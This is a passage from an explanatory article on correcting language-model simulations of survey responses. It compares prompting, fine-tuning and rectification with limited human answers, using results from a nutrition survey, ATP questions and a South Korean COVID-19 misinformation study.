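| Model's prediction | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| After a shared correction of −6 points | 54% | 50% | 52% |

The national figure is now correct, but the corrected results show more support among men when women are more supportive. More interviews would not fix this, because they would only make the shared six-point correction more precise. The pollster has to calculate separate corrections, −10 for men and −2 for women. That requires enough interviews in each group, because a correction based on 30 people can easily have a margin of error of 18 points.

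Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, found this problem in a national nutrition survey. A shared correction reduced the error for six of the seven groups they report, including Black and Mexican American people and two income groups. The error fell from 13.9 to 8.7 percent for men but rose from 4.6 to 7.3 percent for women.

### How to divide a fixed number of human answers

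Krsteski and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning, with and without rectification, on the nutrition survey and two ATP questions. The prompts contained either demographic traits or a persona based on the respondent's earlier answers. The fine-tuned models were trained on either earlier rounds of the same survey or SubPOP. For rectification, they used 100 human answers.

| Method | Average error, uncorrected | Average error, rectified with a tuned weight | Gain in effective sample size |
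|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on earlier rounds | 35% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning on SubPOP | 86% | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Demographic prompt | 56% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Persona from earlier answers | 51% | 5.4% | 6.9% |

SubPOP's average is so poor mainly because one question required a number (daily calories), while SubPOP trains a model to choose between lettered options. On the two ATP questions, its error before correction was about the same as that of demographic prompts. SubPOP's average advantage over prompting therefore may not hold on every question.

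Rectification reduced the error far more than the choice between prompting and fine-tuning did. But the tuned weights on the models' answers averaged only 0.05 to 0.30, so most of that accuracy came from the 100 interviews. The largest gain in effective sample size was 14 percent, for the persona prompt on the nutrition survey. With the weight fixed at 1, the estimates were less precise than those from the interviews alone for all 12 combinations of method and question.

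Human answers can also be used to fine-tune the model, but the same answers shouldn't be used for both fine-tuning and rectification. A model's errors on answers it has trained on understate its errors on other people. Krsteski and colleagues therefore divided 1,000 answers from the nutrition survey between fine-tuning and rectification in five different proportions. The error was lowest with 20 percent for fine-tuning and 80 percent for rectification. Gains in efficiency peaked when 80 percent went to fine-tuning, but they were very uncertain and came with a larger error. The researchers recommend using most answers for rectification, although the exact shares come from a single question about food.

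For one national average, it may be better not to fine-tune. If 200 of 1,000 survey answers go to fine-tuning, only 800 remain for the estimate. For that estimate to beat the plain average of all 1,000, the model has to explain more than 20 percent of the variation between people, which means a correlation of at least 0.45. If 800 answers go to fine-tuning, it has to explain more than 80 percent. Few models come close to that on opinion questions.

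Fine-tuning makes more sense when the training answers come from old surveys or when one model will be used for many questions. Cross-fitting lets every answer help with both training and correction, but it requires several training runs. The researcher divides the answers into several parts, trains on all but one, predicts the part left out, and repeats this for each part.

Pollsters can also divide interviews unevenly between questions. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes fewer interviews for questions on which a model's answers are informative and more for the rest. However, pollsters can't tell which questions those are until some people have answered them.

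### A comparison with only 74 people

Studies often start with a small pilot survey, and *Beyond the Mean*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, compares all three methods in that situation. It uses a May 2020 survey in which 1,466 South Koreans judged the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19. The researchers used the answers of 74 people to predict those of the other 1,392. They measured each person's discernment as their average rating of the true claims minus their average rating of the false ones.

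They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-8B with LoRA. One wrote its answer as text, while the other had a classifier head, a small added network that gives a probability for each possible answer.

| Method | Distance from the real distribution | Correlation with individuals | Match with real links between traits and discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, one claim at a time | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
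| Prompt with five people's answers, all claims together | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuning, written answers | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuning, classifier head | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.85 |

Lower is better in the first column of figures and higher in the other two. Fine-tuning with a classifier head did best on all three measures, while fine-tuning with written answers did worse than a simple prompt. The details of fine-tuning may matter more than the choice between fine-tuning and prompting. Each version comes from a single training run, and only the advantage in distance exceeds the statistical uncertainty. The best model reproduced the links between traits and discernment much worse among conservatives (0.40) than in the whole sample (0.85).

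Rectification produces only averages here, so it is not in the table. It improved the worst prompt's average rating of false claims, moving it from 1.77 to 2.12 on a four-point scale, where the real average was 2.04. But it also moved a nearly perfect estimate of 2.02 to 2.11. All four prompting methods ended at 2.11 or 2.12, probably because the 74 people in the pilot believed false claims slightly more than the full sample did. With so few interviews, chance differences in the pilot can distort the average more than the model's bias does. Rectification barely changed the fine-tuned models' figures, because the researchers had trained those models on data from the same 74 people.

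### Which method suits which purpose?

The choice depends on whether the user needs a number or a model.

| Purpose | Best-supported choice |
|---|---|
| One national figure on a new question, with money for at least 100 interviews | Rectification with a tuned weight |
| A figure for a question that surveys have asked for years | Rectification of an ordinary statistical model's predictions |
| A rough forecast with no interviews on the question | Survey fine-tuning, or calibrated percentages from a strong model |
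| Simulated respondents for pilot tests and follow-up questions | Survey fine-tuning |
| A less skewed chatbot | None of the three on present evidence |

Rectification is the only one of these methods with a statistical guarantee, but the guarantee covers only the figure that the interviews correct. In the earlier example, the pollster can publish 53 percent, but the model will still answer 62 percent the next time someone asks. Its answers to related questions, simulated interviews and story characters also stay the same. Krsteski and colleagues therefore recommend using all the available answers for fine-tuning when the aim is the best model for further questions.

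Fine-tuning and rectification can also be combined. A pollster can fine-tune a model on old surveys to improve its predictions, then interview new people to correct the remaining errors. The margin of error will shrink if the fine-tuning has helped. If it has made the model worse, a tuned weight on the predictions will be small, so they will have little effect on the estimate.
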